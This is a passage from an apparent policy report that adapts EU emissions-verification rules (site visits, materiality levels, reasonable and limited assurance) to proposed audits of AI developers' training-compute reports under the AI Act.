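In 2024, the EU made virtual visits a routine option for aircraft operators. Article 34b took effect on 16 May, according to Better Regulation's *Virtual site visits for the verification of aircraft operator's emission reports* (2024). It allows virtual visits without an emergency or the authority's approval, but the verifier must be able to reach all the relevant data remotely, and its risk analysis must justify the decision. A physical visit is still compulsory in the same three situations as for installations, and usually also if the operator failed to meet its obligations in the previous period, for example by surrendering too few allowances.

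*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) sets separate rules for the carbon border levy. The first year always requires a physical visit. After that, the verifier may hold a virtual visit or waive the visit only if a verifier went in person the year before. Neither option is allowed after certain changes at the factory, such as a new production process, a different energy supply or a new monitoring method.

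| | EU ETS installations | Aircraft operators | Carbon border levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual visits without an emergency | No | Yes | Yes, if a verifier visited in person the year before |
| Who approves them | Not applicable | The verifier alone | The verifier alone |
| Minimum frequency of physical visits | Every third year | Every third year | Every second year |

These frequencies have exceptions. Small aircraft operators that use a simplified reporting tool may need no visit. Under the levy, a power plant that uses nothing that can emit greenhouse gases, such as a wind farm, can qualify for a waiver if it has had one physical visit in the previous five reporting periods.

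Under the levy, verifiers have more freedom to waive site visits than they do at installations under the EU ETS, but they must visit more often. The European Commission justifies this flexibility by citing the cost and administrative burden of visits. However, the client chooses the verifier, and a verifier that can waive a visit without approval can save its client money by doing so.

Under the 2018 regulation as amended in 2024, a verification report must state whether a site visit was virtual and, if so, why and when the last physical visit took place. According to the amendment's preamble, available on Eurlexa, experience had shown that this information was needed.

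### Do remote checks miss more?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the errors that emissions verifiers find in virtual and physical visits. The available evidence is mainly officials' opinions from 2020, when they had little experience to go on.

Hissnauer expected virtual visits to be as effective as physical ones at simple plants with experienced verifiers. The operator would have to demonstrate its system more actively, and verifiers would spend less time on safety preparations and travel between sites. But some evidence exists only on paper at the plant, connections can be poor, and a central control room may produce too much data to check remotely. Hissnauer also wanted to rule out virtual visits for new clients, and saw difficulties at complicated plants where materials and heat flow between units.

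Prendergast was more cautious, saying that a virtual visit can work well but "does not replace a real site visit". The Irish agency reported one successful case, a verifier's virtual visit to a site that was closing down. "Successful" meant that the verifier could give reasonable assurance, so the case does not show whether the verifier missed anything.

Article 34a required a physical visit after each emergency virtual visit, so accreditation bodies could have counted the errors that virtual visits missed and physical visits found. The count might have been too low, because verifiers would have had some reason not to look hard for their own mistakes, but it would still have been better evidence than opinions.

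Neither the Gujarat experiment nor Short and colleagues' study of factory audits compared physical visits with remote ones, but the Gujarat experiment provides some indirect evidence. Auditors there reported dishonestly despite visiting the plants, although the back-checks that exposed them also required plant visits.

It is unclear how much verifiers miss by working remotely. They seem most likely to miss things that aren't in the records, because on a video call the operator usually decides where to point the camera.

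### Where is the site of a training run?

For an installation, the site is essentially the plant. For aircraft operators, Article 3 of the regulation defines it as the places where people manage the monitoring process and control and store the relevant data, so verifiers do not have to inspect every aircraft. The definition for fuel suppliers is similar.

Under the European Commission's guide to verification in aviation, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2026), electronic databases can in some cases count as the site, and the verifier can examine them remotely. The verifier must still visit the head office and justify remote access in its risk analysis, and the operator must show that it has reliable internal controls.

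The aviation definition seems a good model for checking the figures in a compute report, since an auditor can read a scheduler's logs from anywhere. It would work less well for finding what the report omits. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, keeps its own records of flights, so a verifier can check from a desk whether an airline has left any out, but no outside organisation keeps a similar record of training runs.

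A data centre is the closest equivalent to the glassworks, and a visit would provide evidence that the logs cannot. The table is an inference from what each place contains.

| Place | What an auditor could check there | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own desk | Job logs, utilisation records, invoices and electricity bills | Whether the records match the machines |
| Developer's office | How staff label jobs, who can edit the logs, and whether the engineers' account of the run fits the records | How many chips exist |
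| Data centre | The number and model of chips, and equipment missing from the developer's records | What the chips were computing, and what was there before the visit |

At the data centre, the auditor could test the developer's inventory in both directions. They would first pick chips at random from the purchase records and ask to see them, to check that they exist. They would then pick chips at random in the hall and look for them in the records. If 10% of the chips in the hall were unlisted, a random sample of 50 would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. The second test would be hard to do by video, because an employee carrying the camera could avoid the unlisted racks.

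Unlisted chips could make a large difference. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days. But the auditor would not know whether the chips had been used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Visiting one data centre would also not reveal another that the developer had not mentioned.

Electricity bills could provide a rough check without a visit. Suppose a hall has 6,000 listed chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of 8.4 megawatts. If the bills showed an average of 12 megawatts, the extra 3.6 megawatts could power about 2,600 more chips, and the developer would have to explain the difference. The bills would be most useful where a developer owns its chips and has no cloud invoices.

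The timing of a site visit matters more for a training run than for a furnace, because a furnace usually stays in place, while a developer may rearrange or replace the chips after a run. The European Commission recommends that emissions verifiers start work during the year they are checking, and a compute auditor could similarly visit during the run. The auditor could then see how many chips the run was using and compare live utilisation readings with the figures in the later compute report.

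### Rented chips, foreign data centres and secrets

A developer that rents chips cannot invite an auditor into somebody else's data centre. Its training run may also share the building with many other customers' work, so counting the chips there would reveal little about the run. The cloud company's allocation and billing records would be more useful.

Under the EU's emissions rules, a gas-fired plant can sometimes avoid a site visit because its gas passes through a fiscal meter, which is subject to legal controls. No similar controls cover how cloud companies count chip-hours. But an independent auditor could test a cloud company's counting system once a year, and the auditors of all its customers could rely on the result. That would be cheaper than sending each auditor to the same data centre, although a mistake in the test would affect every audit that relied on it.

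Developers may also train models outside the EU, where the European Commission could not simply send inspectors. A private auditor could visit a data centre in Texas, for example, if the developer agreed to it in the audit contract. The carbon border levy already relies on visits to factories abroad. If a developer refused access, the auditor could decline to approve its compute report, as an emissions verifier can when an operator withholds information. The law could then treat the model as above the threshold until the developer let an auditor in. To limit travel when a run is spread over data centres in several countries, the auditor could visit the largest site and one other chosen at random.

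Security might be a stronger objection to remote access than to visits. An outside account that can read training logs gives hackers another way in. The European Commission's aviation guide suggests that verifiers take measures to protect data during virtual visits, but an AI developer might reasonably want to keep its logs on its own machines. An auditor could instead work at the developer's office, using a read-only account and taking no copies away. The auditor should run their own searches, because an extract prepared by the developer might leave out important jobs.

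Visitors to the data centre could learn trade secrets from the layout of the chips and the cables between them. A developer might therefore ban cameras, which would also rule out a video tour. It could escort the auditor and forbid notes about anything irrelevant to the count, but it should not choose which racks the auditor examines.

### When a visit should be compulsory

No rules yet specify when compute auditors must visit a site. The following proposal is an inference from the emissions rules. An auditor should visit the developer's office for every audit, and any data centre where the developer trained on its own chips if:

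- the auditor has not audited the developer before;
- nobody from the audit firm has visited the data centre in the past two years;
- the developer has added many chips, or changed its scheduler or its method of measuring utilisation, since the last visit;
- electricity bills or purchase records suggest more chips than the developer has listed; or
- the reported total is between half the legal threshold and the threshold itself.

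The two-year limit should be based on calendar time rather than the number of audits, because a developer might go several years without a reportable run. The last condition would also require changing the law, because developers do not currently have to report totals below the threshold.

For runs on rented chips, the auditor could skip visiting the data centre if an independent auditor had tested the cloud company's counting system in the past year. A virtual tour should replace a required visit only in an emergency, and a physical visit should follow.

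Large developers change their clusters so often that these conditions would probably require a data-centre visit for most runs on their own chips. The workload would still be manageable. If two auditors each spent three days on site for each of 30 audits a year, the visits would take 180 working days, plus travel. With so few cases, the AI Office could also approve every exception itself, which would prevent auditors from waiving visits to please a client.

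## How much error an audit should tolerate

Even an auditor who has inspected the chips and searched the logs will rarely arrive at exactly the developer's total. Emissions verifiers have the same problem, and EU law limits how large an error they can leave uncorrected and still approve a report. The limit is a percentage of the reported total, which works well for emissions because companies pay for them by the tonne. It works less well for training compute, where an error matters mainly if it could put the total on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

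### The 5% and 2% levels

Article 23 of the European Commission's 2018 regulation on verification sets the materiality level, above which misstatements count as material. The level is 5% of total reported emissions for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and 2% for larger ones. The last column of the table uses the illustrative price of €70 a tonne.

| Reported emissions (tonnes) | Level | Level in tonnes | Value |
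|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5% | 2,000 | €140,000 |
| 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 | €1.4 million |
| 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 | €840,000 |

An installation that emits 600,000 tonnes therefore has less room for error, even in tonnes, than one that emits 400,000. Article 23 gives no reason for the two levels, but large plants account for more of the system's emissions and can more easily afford precise meters. Aircraft operators have the same two levels and dividing line. For the data that operators submit to obtain free allowances, the level is 5% for plants of any size.

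If the glassworks left out the gas it burned in August, it would report 60,425 tonnes instead of 65,100. The materiality level would be 5% of the reported figure, or 3,021 tonnes. The missing 4,675 tonnes would exceed that level, so the verifier could not approve the report until the glassworks corrected it.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that do not

Under Article 22, a verifier must tell the operator about every misstatement it finds, and the operator must correct them all, even those below the 5% level. The level matters only for errors that remain when the verifier issues its report. The verifier asks the operator to explain the causes of these errors and judges whether they are material, alone or together. Three uncorrected omissions of 2% each would be material at a plant with a 5% level, because they add up to 6%.

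The regulation's definition of a misstatement excludes permitted measurement uncertainty. Suppose the monitoring rules permit an uncertainty of 2% for the glassworks' gas meter, and the meter reads 1.5% low all year without anyone noticing. The works would report about 840 tonnes too little, but this would not count as a misstatement. If a clerk instead left out 840 tonnes by mistyping an invoice, the error would be a misstatement, and the works would have to correct it once the verifier pointed it out. For the meter, the verifier must still confirm that the information behind the uncertainty figure, such as the calibration certificate, is valid.

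A verifier can also judge an error below the materiality level to be material because of its size, nature and circumstances. The definition also covers any error that could affect how the authority treats the report. For example, countries may exempt installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes. If a plant reported 24,600 tonnes but had left out 700, the error would be less than 3% of the total, but the plant would be over the limit. The verifier must record its reasons so that the independent reviewer and the accreditation body can check them.

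This exception applies to a few unusual cases in emissions, but it could be the most important part of the rule for compute, because the legal duties depend on a compute threshold.

### Two estimates of the same run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and reports 40% utilisation. The hardware-based formula gives:

20,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

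The model has 400 billion parameters and processed 25 trillion tokens, so the parameter-based formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results differ by about 4%, within a 5% level. But if utilisation was 35%, the hardware-based figure falls by 12.5%, far more than a 5% level allows, to about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To know the total to within 5%, an auditor would have to know the utilisation rate to within two percentage points, even if every other input were exact.

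Smaller errors can also add up, because the formula multiplies its inputs. If the developer understated the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation rate by 2% each, the total would be about 6% too low.

The close match between the two estimates may also be less reassuring than it looks. Erben and colleagues define utilisation by comparing the tokens a model processes per second with the maximum that the chips could handle. A developer who calculates it this way, with T as the number of tokens per second, uses:

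U = (6 × P × T) ÷ (N × H)

When the developer puts this U into the hardware-based formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × P × T × L. Since T × L is the total number of tokens, this is the same as the parameter-based formula, and the two will agree even if the token count is false. In this example, U would be 38.6%, and rounding it up to 40% would explain the whole gap.

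An auditor who wants a real cross-check therefore needs a utilisation rate from another source, such as the chips' activity counters. Erben and colleagues also suggest making a separate estimate from the energy used in training.

### How accurate the two methods are

Erben and colleagues found an average 1.4-fold gap between the two methods across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, that the methods differ by at most a factor of two (*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*). The large standard deviation suggests that a few of the 23 pairs differed by more than that.

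One proposal is for developers to report two estimates of training compute and for regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. But that 18% doesn't measure how far the mean is from the true figure. If both estimates leave out the same fine-tuning run, the mean leaves it out too. A developer who understated just one estimate by 20% would still lower the mean by about 11%.

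Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, a limit chosen because it is slightly more than the 18% left after averaging. Under this rule, a developer that had tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.125 × 10^25 in total. They argue that errors of this size matter little because compute thresholds work on a scale of tenfold steps. When they discuss checking reports, their example of an implausible gap between the two estimates is more than tenfold. Such tolerances are reasonable for finding the world's largest models, but not for deciding whether a particular model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

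An auditor should be able to estimate compute much more accurately than these comparisons suggest. The 23 models come from Epoch AI's database, which depends on what developers disclose. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database, papers often do not state such figures clearly, and the database records how confident the group is in its estimates. An auditor with full access could count the parameters exactly and the tokens almost exactly. A more detailed calculation would remove the error of about 6% that the simple formula produced for Llama 3.1 405B. Frequent hardware failures need not make much difference either. During Llama's training, a GPU failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

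For the main stage of training, an auditor could probably get within a few per cent of the true total. Compute used for reinforcement learning and data generation would be harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues caution that neither method gives the exact figure, partly because the result depends on how software translates the model into instructions for the chips. They recommend allowing a margin of error.

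### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow a wide margin of error. A developer may estimate training compute by any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate within "an overall error margin of 30%" of the reported figure. The Commission explains that precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete.

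For a report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be within the margin and still be on the opposite side of the threshold from the true total. The guidelines do not specify what happens in that case. Under the guidelines, developers whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute use, so presumably the margin excuses an imprecise estimate, but a developer that later learns it has crossed the threshold must still notify.

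The 30% margin is more like the permitted uncertainty of a gas meter than a materiality level, and the difference could change an audit's outcome. In the earlier example of a run across two data centres, the developer reported 9.94 × 10^24 FLOP because it had left out the training examples it rejected. The correct total was 1.07 × 10^25, about 8% higher and well within the margin. Auditors could approve this report if they treated the 30% as a materiality level. If it covered only measurement uncertainty, the omission would be a misstatement that the developer had to correct.

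The phrase "overall error margin" could support either reading, so rules for auditors would have to settle which one applies. It would make sense for the margin to cover inputs the developer can only estimate, such as utilisation, but never a job the developer left out.

The margin should also be narrower once training is over. A 30% margin is sensible for a forecast, since nobody yet knows how long the run will last or how efficiently the chips will work. After the run, the developer has the logs, so the rules could require a final report to meet a 10% margin.

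Rounding is a smaller problem and easy to avoid. Under the guidelines, developers should notify the Commission of their total to two significant figures. A total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would appear as 1.0 × 10^25, and that difference alone would use up most of a 5% level, so auditors should check the unrounded figure.

### Why a percentage suits a tax better than a threshold

Every tonne that the glassworks leaves out of its report saves it the price of one allowance. At €70 a tonne, an error of 1% is worth about €46,000, and ten times as much at a plant ten times the size. A percentage limit on error therefore keeps the money at stake in proportion to the total bill, much as it would for a tax.

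The AI Act's extra duties do not grow with each additional operation. They begin all at once, above 10^25 FLOP, so the important question is whether correcting an error would move the total across that line. If a report gives a total of R, below a threshold of T, the understatement needed to hide a crossing, as a share of the report, is:

(T − R) ÷ R

If a report gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total would have to be 11.1% higher to reach the threshold of 10^25. It would have to be about 2% higher for a report of 9.8 × 10^24 and 100% higher for a report of 5 × 10^24. A 5% error tolerance would therefore be too loose for the report of 9.8 × 10^24 and needlessly strict for the one of 5 × 10^24.

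Far above the threshold, accuracy matters even less. If a developer reported 10^26 FLOP, its EU duties would change only if it had overstated its compute tenfold. The figure could still matter if the developer argues that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, because the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold. California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26, so an error too small to affect the developer's EU duties could decide whether it falls under that law.

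### Three possible rules

A compute audit could set its materiality level at a fixed percentage, as emissions verifiers do. It could instead treat an error as material only if correcting it would move the total across the threshold. Or it could penalise only understatement. The table applies these three rules to four hypothetical reports, using 5% for the first and third.

| Reported total (FLOP) | Correct total (FLOP) | Error | Fixed 5% | Distance from threshold | Understatement over 5% |
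|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 3% too low | Not material | Material | Not material |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 8% too low | Material | Not material | Material |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 10% too high | Material | Material | Not material |
| 5.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 20% too low | Material | Not material | Material |

**A fixed percentage** is simple, and auditors know before they start how precise they have to be. But it would let through the report of 9.8 × 10^24, the only one in the table that wrongly exempts a developer from the EU's extra duties. The emissions rules would probably cover this case through their exception for errors that affect how the authority treats a report. That exception depends on the verifier's opinion, though, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. For compute, the law could make any error that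 hides a threshold crossing automatically material.

**A level set by distance** from the threshold fits the AI Act best, but close to the threshold it would require more precision than any method can provide. For a report of 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, the auditor would have to rule out an error of 0.5%. Far below the threshold, the level would be too lax. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 might do better to report 4 × 10^24 than 9.9 × 10^24, because an auditor of the lower figure would plan to look only for errors of 150% or more. Hiding two-thirds of a training run is harder than hiding a sixth, though, and the model might perform suspiciously well for its reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmark results to spot-check models that are clearly below the threshold.

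The threshold could also change, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. Today an auditor could approve a report of 9 × 10^25 without checking it very precisely, but after such a change the threshold would be only 11% above that figure. Capping the tolerated error at 5% or 10% would reduce both this problem and the temptation to report a very low figure.

A one-sided rule, which tolerates overestimates but not underestimates, has some precedent in the emissions system. When an operator is missing data and cannot get a substitute method approved in time, the verifier must check that the operator's own approach does not underestimate emissions. Similarly, for chips that run several jobs in different number formats, Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest format, even though this may overstate the total. Under a one-sided rule, a developer with imperfect records would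 round up, and the auditor would have less to dispute.

Overstating a model's training compute could wrongly exempt companies that modify the model from duties that apply when they use more than one-third of the original compute. Suppose the original model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer reported 3 × 10^25. The limit for modifiers would rise from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25, and a company that used 9 × 10^24 would escape those duties. Inflated totals could also mislead the Commission when it decides whether to raise the threshold.

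The emissions rules cover errors in both directions where operators could gain by overstating. For example, when an operator fills gaps in the data used to calculate its free allowances, the verifier must check for overestimates as well as underestimates.

### A combined rule

The best choice is probably a combination, which would keep a fixed percentage for ordinary errors and add a stricter test at the threshold. Under this proposal, an uncorrected misstatement would be material if:

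- it was more than 5% of the reported total, in either direction;
- correcting it would move the total across a legal threshold, however small the error; or
- the developer made it deliberately.

As in the emissions system, developers would have to correct smaller errors too, and permitted uncertainty would not count as a misstatement. Excluding that uncertainty makes the 5% threshold more realistic than it first appears. In the run on 20,000 chips, the auditor might not be able to tell whether utilisation was 35% or 40%. If the developer had disclosed this uncertainty and the rules permitted it, the auditor could still approve the report, because the total would be far above 10^25 FLOP at either figure. But if the developer had left out a fine-tuning run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6% of the reported total, and refused to add it, the auditor would have to withhold approval.

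Near the threshold, uncertainty needs a rule of its own. A developer could count as below the line only if its total would stay there after adding the permitted uncertainty, u:

R × (1 + u) ≤ 10^25

The highest total that passes is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP with an uncertainty of 30%, 9.1 × 10^24 with 10%, and 9.5 × 10^24 with 5%. Developers with better records could train larger models and still pass, which would give them a reason to measure utilisation carefully.

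The objection is that this would lower the threshold for developers with poor records, but the AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that figure itself and can designate a model below it, but designation depends on the model's capabilities or impact, not on how good its developer's records are. A milder version would only require developers in the uncertain range to submit a compute report and have it audited. This would need new legislation. A developer with a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an uncertainty of 30% would then pay for an audit, but it would not have to assess systemic risks or report serious incidents unless the audit showed that its model was above the threshold.

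## What level of assurance a compute audit could give

A limit on errors is of little use unless the auditor looks hard enough to find them. Suppose two auditors approve the same report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP under a rule that tolerates errors of up to 5%. One has traced hundreds of entries back to the original logs, while the other has read the report and interviewed two engineers. The first auditor's approval justifies much more confidence than the second's. Audit standards call this degree of confidence the level of assurance.

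### Reasonable and limited assurance

Article 7 of the European Commission's 2018 regulation requires emissions verifiers to aim for reasonable assurance. The same level applies in ETS2, the EU's separate trading system for fuels used in buildings and road transport, according to the Commission's 2025 guidance. EU law requires only limited assurance for large companies' sustainability reports, which cover environmental and social matters.

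ISSA 5000 is a new standard for sustainability reports from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also wrote ISAE 3000. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), it covers greenhouse gas figures and both levels of assurance, and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The table summarises the comparison in the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025).

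| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The auditor found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong | In the auditor's opinion, the report is right in all material respects |
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher | Low |
| Where the auditor looks for risks | In each disclosure as a whole | In each separate claim behind a disclosure |
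| If the planned tests find nothing suspicious | The auditor can stop | The auditor can stop only with enough evidence for a positive opinion |

In a compute audit, the disclosure would be the developer's total training compute. The claims behind it would include that the developer counted every relevant job, recorded the right number of chip-hours and measured utilisation correctly. For limited assurance, an auditor might compare the developer's two estimates, interview its engineers and check that the total is compatible with the cloud bill. The audit could end there unless something looked wrong, in which case the auditor would have to investigate until they could tell whether the report was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to test each claim even if everything looked fine.

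Limited assurance can give readers anything from slightly more than an inconsequential amount of confidence to just less than reasonable assurance. The IAASB sets no minimum for testing and leaves the amount to the auditor's judgement. It acknowledges that the practical difference between limited and reasonable assurance may be hard to understand.

Reasonable assurance generally costs more because it takes more work. Earlier EU rules required the European Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance of sustainability reports by October 2028, after assessing whether this was feasible. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) removed that requirement because lawmakers wanted to avoid higher costs for companies, according to the Council of the European Union's text. Limited assurance remains mandatory, with a standard due by 1 July 2027, according to Accountancy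 Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026).

### The four possible opinions

An emissions verifier has to choose one of the four opinions in Article 27 of the 2018 regulation. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Opinion | At the glassworks | In a compute audit |
|---|---|---|
| The report is satisfactory | The operator has added the missing gas for August | The developer has added a missing fine-tuning run |
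| The report contains uncorrected material misstatements | The operator refuses to add the gas | The developer refuses to add the run |
| The verifier could not get enough evidence | A fire has destroyed the meter records | The developer has deleted its utilisation records |
| Breaches of the monitoring rules make the figures too unclear | The operator switched to an unapproved meter, and nobody can tell how this affected the total | The developer changed its counting method during the run and did not record when |

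Compute auditors could use the fourth opinion in the same way only if the law changed, because nobody currently approves a developer's method in advance.

None of the four opinions offers limited assurance, so a verifier who cannot reach reasonable assurance has to state that the evidence is insufficient and cannot issue a weaker approval. A similar rule for compute would give developers a good reason to keep their logs. But it could lead to many failed audits in the first year, when few developers would have kept records with an auditor in mind.

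### How risk determines the amount of testing

The regulation defines reasonable assurance in words, but auditors often use a simple risk model to plan their work. It has three parts:

- Inherent risk is the risk that a figure contains a material error before anyone checks it. For compute, it would be high if a run used several data centres and complicated training methods.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct such an error.
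- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too.

Multiplying them gives the risk that the auditor approves a report that is materially wrong, which the emissions rules call verification risk:

V = I × C × D

Suppose the inherent risk is 0.8 and the control risk is 0.5. The chance of a material error in the report that reaches the auditor is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the auditor will accept a 5% risk of approving a wrong report, the highest acceptable detection risk is:

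D = 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The auditor therefore needs to test enough records to have at least an 87.5% chance of finding a material error. Suppose the logs divide the cluster's work into thousands of blocks of equal size, and a material error would affect at least 5% of them. The chance that k random checks all miss the error is 0.95^k, which first falls below 0.125 at 41 checks. The table shows how the number of checks changes with the auditor's assumptions, with inherent risk held at 0.8. The 20% risk in the last row is only an illustrative figure for limited assurance.

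| Acceptable risk of a wrong approval | Control risk | Highest detection risk | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.625 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 41 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.0625 | 55 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 |

The formula's precision is somewhat misleading. The European Commission's 2012 guidance on sampling calls the formula conceptual and says samples based on judgement are appropriate for most verifications. It also suggests minimum samples for testing a company's own checks. For example, if staff check a meter every week, the verifier should examine at least 10 of the year's 52 checks when the combined inherent and control risk is high, and at least five when it is low.

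An auditor who wants to save time could lower the control risk from 0.5 to 0.1 and do 10 checks instead of 41. The developer's controls might justify this, but an outsider would find it hard to tell. Setting control risk at 1, which gives no credit for the developer's internal checks, would be safer in a first audit. It also makes sense when a total is just below the threshold, because managers who wanted to understate the total could tell their staff to ignore the controls.

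The model also depends on the auditor recognising any error they see. If the developer had falsified the original logs, the auditor could check all of them and find nothing wrong. Even with genuine logs, a random sample can only reveal errors in the records it is drawn from. The Commission's guidance therefore requires the verifier to confirm that the full set of records is complete before sampling from it. Confirming this is often the hardest part of checking training compute.

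### One training run or all of them

A compute audit may have to test two claims: that the declared run used the stated amount of compute, and that there were no undeclared runs. An auditor could be confident about the first claim and know almost nothing about the second.

An auditor can find unsupported figures for a declared run by tracing the reported total back to the logs. To find compute that the developer left out, the auditor has to pick jobs from the scheduler's logs or the cloud invoices and check whether they appear in the report. Developers usually gain from reporting too little, so most of the testing should start from the logs and invoices.

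Erben and colleagues examine both claims in their study for the European Commission's research centre. For declared runs, they suggest comparing the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, but warn that this would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures for both.

Erben and colleagues also suggest using cloud companies' data. If a customer used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks, it was probably training a large model. This evidence is weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a developer could split its work among several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators might struggle to demand the records. They therefore consider a voluntary system, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof. An audit requirement would make it harder for developers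 to avoid asking, because an auditor could decline to approve the report if the data were missing.

Finding undeclared runs requires a different kind of investigation. Erben and colleagues discuss two main approaches:

- Cloud companies could identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering.
- Regulators could keep a map of large clusters and their owners. They could start from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and require chip sellers to report large orders. Satellite images and data on energy use might reveal other clusters, but Erben and colleagues would reserve such intrusive monitoring mainly for companies under suspicion.

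A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about three days, and one a tenth as large could do so in about a month. The EU would therefore need a much lower reporting limit for its map to include every cluster that could cross the threshold. The AI Office would have to compile the map and share it with private auditors, because they have no power to demand sales records from chip companies.

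Whistleblowers could expose both false totals and undeclared runs. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues leave open whether staff at developers and cloud companies need more protection. An auditor should take any whistleblower's report seriously, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that a developer had declared everything.

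### Making the second claim testable

An auditor could test a narrower version of the second claim: that there were no other reportable runs on the clusters the developer has listed. The run in the previous section used 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The same chips provide 175.2 million chip-hours in a year, so the developer would have to account for the other 132 million. It might have used them to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train smaller models, or it might have left the chips idle.

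With these chips and 40% utilisation, an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 5.3% of the cluster's remaining time. At the same risk levels as before, the auditor could again check 41 randomly chosen blocks, this time from the remaining time. If a developer had 200,000 such chips and the same declared run, the hidden run would take up only 0.4% of the remaining time, and the auditor would need about 510 checks.

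That is still a manageable number, but for each check the auditor must establish what the chips were doing, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would choose its job labels carefully. This method also would not reveal a cluster missing from the developer's list.

Reasonable assurance about the declared total seems achievable for a run on rented chips, since the auditor can compare the developer's logs with the cloud company's bills and usage records. It also seems achievable for a run on the developer's own chips if the auditor visits during the run and can check the utilisation records against readings taken at the time. If all the evidence came from the developer after the run, limited assurance would be more appropriate. An auditor could probably offer at most limited assurance about undeclared runs at present, and only for the listed clusters.

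### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for audits of AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how much an auditor can see and how much they have to trust the company. The table lists what matters most for compute. The cost estimates are for full safety and security audits, and Brundage and colleagues describe them as very uncertain.

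| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | Ability to detect undeclared runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | None | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training logs; records of how the company allocated its compute | None | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; continuous monitoring | Major runs, if the compute records are adequate | Several million dollars a year |
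| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware tests; unannounced inspections | Even fairly small runs | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are mainly designed to find honest mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mostly on evidence they have examined themselves, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 audits can detect most attempts at concealment, and AAL-4 audits are meant to work even against a well-funded cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon.

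An audit of one declared run would be closest to AAL-2, because it would use samples of logs and compute allocation records. It should cost much less than a full AAL-2 audit, since the auditor would not have to test the model's behaviour or review the company's security. If independent cloud bills were available, the evidence might be better than AAL-2 requires. A statement that the company had no undeclared runs would need AAL-3, or AAL-4 if the regulator suspected elaborate deception.

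The AALs should not replace reasonable and limited assurance in a compute audit. They describe how well an auditor understands a whole company, while the two traditional levels describe confidence in a particular statement. An auditor could have reasonable assurance about one training run's total compute without knowing much about the rest of the company. The names are also easy to confuse, because "limited assurance" in Brundage and colleagues' scale mainly refers to short tests of an AI system, with little or no checking of compute records.

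### Whether to start with limited assurance

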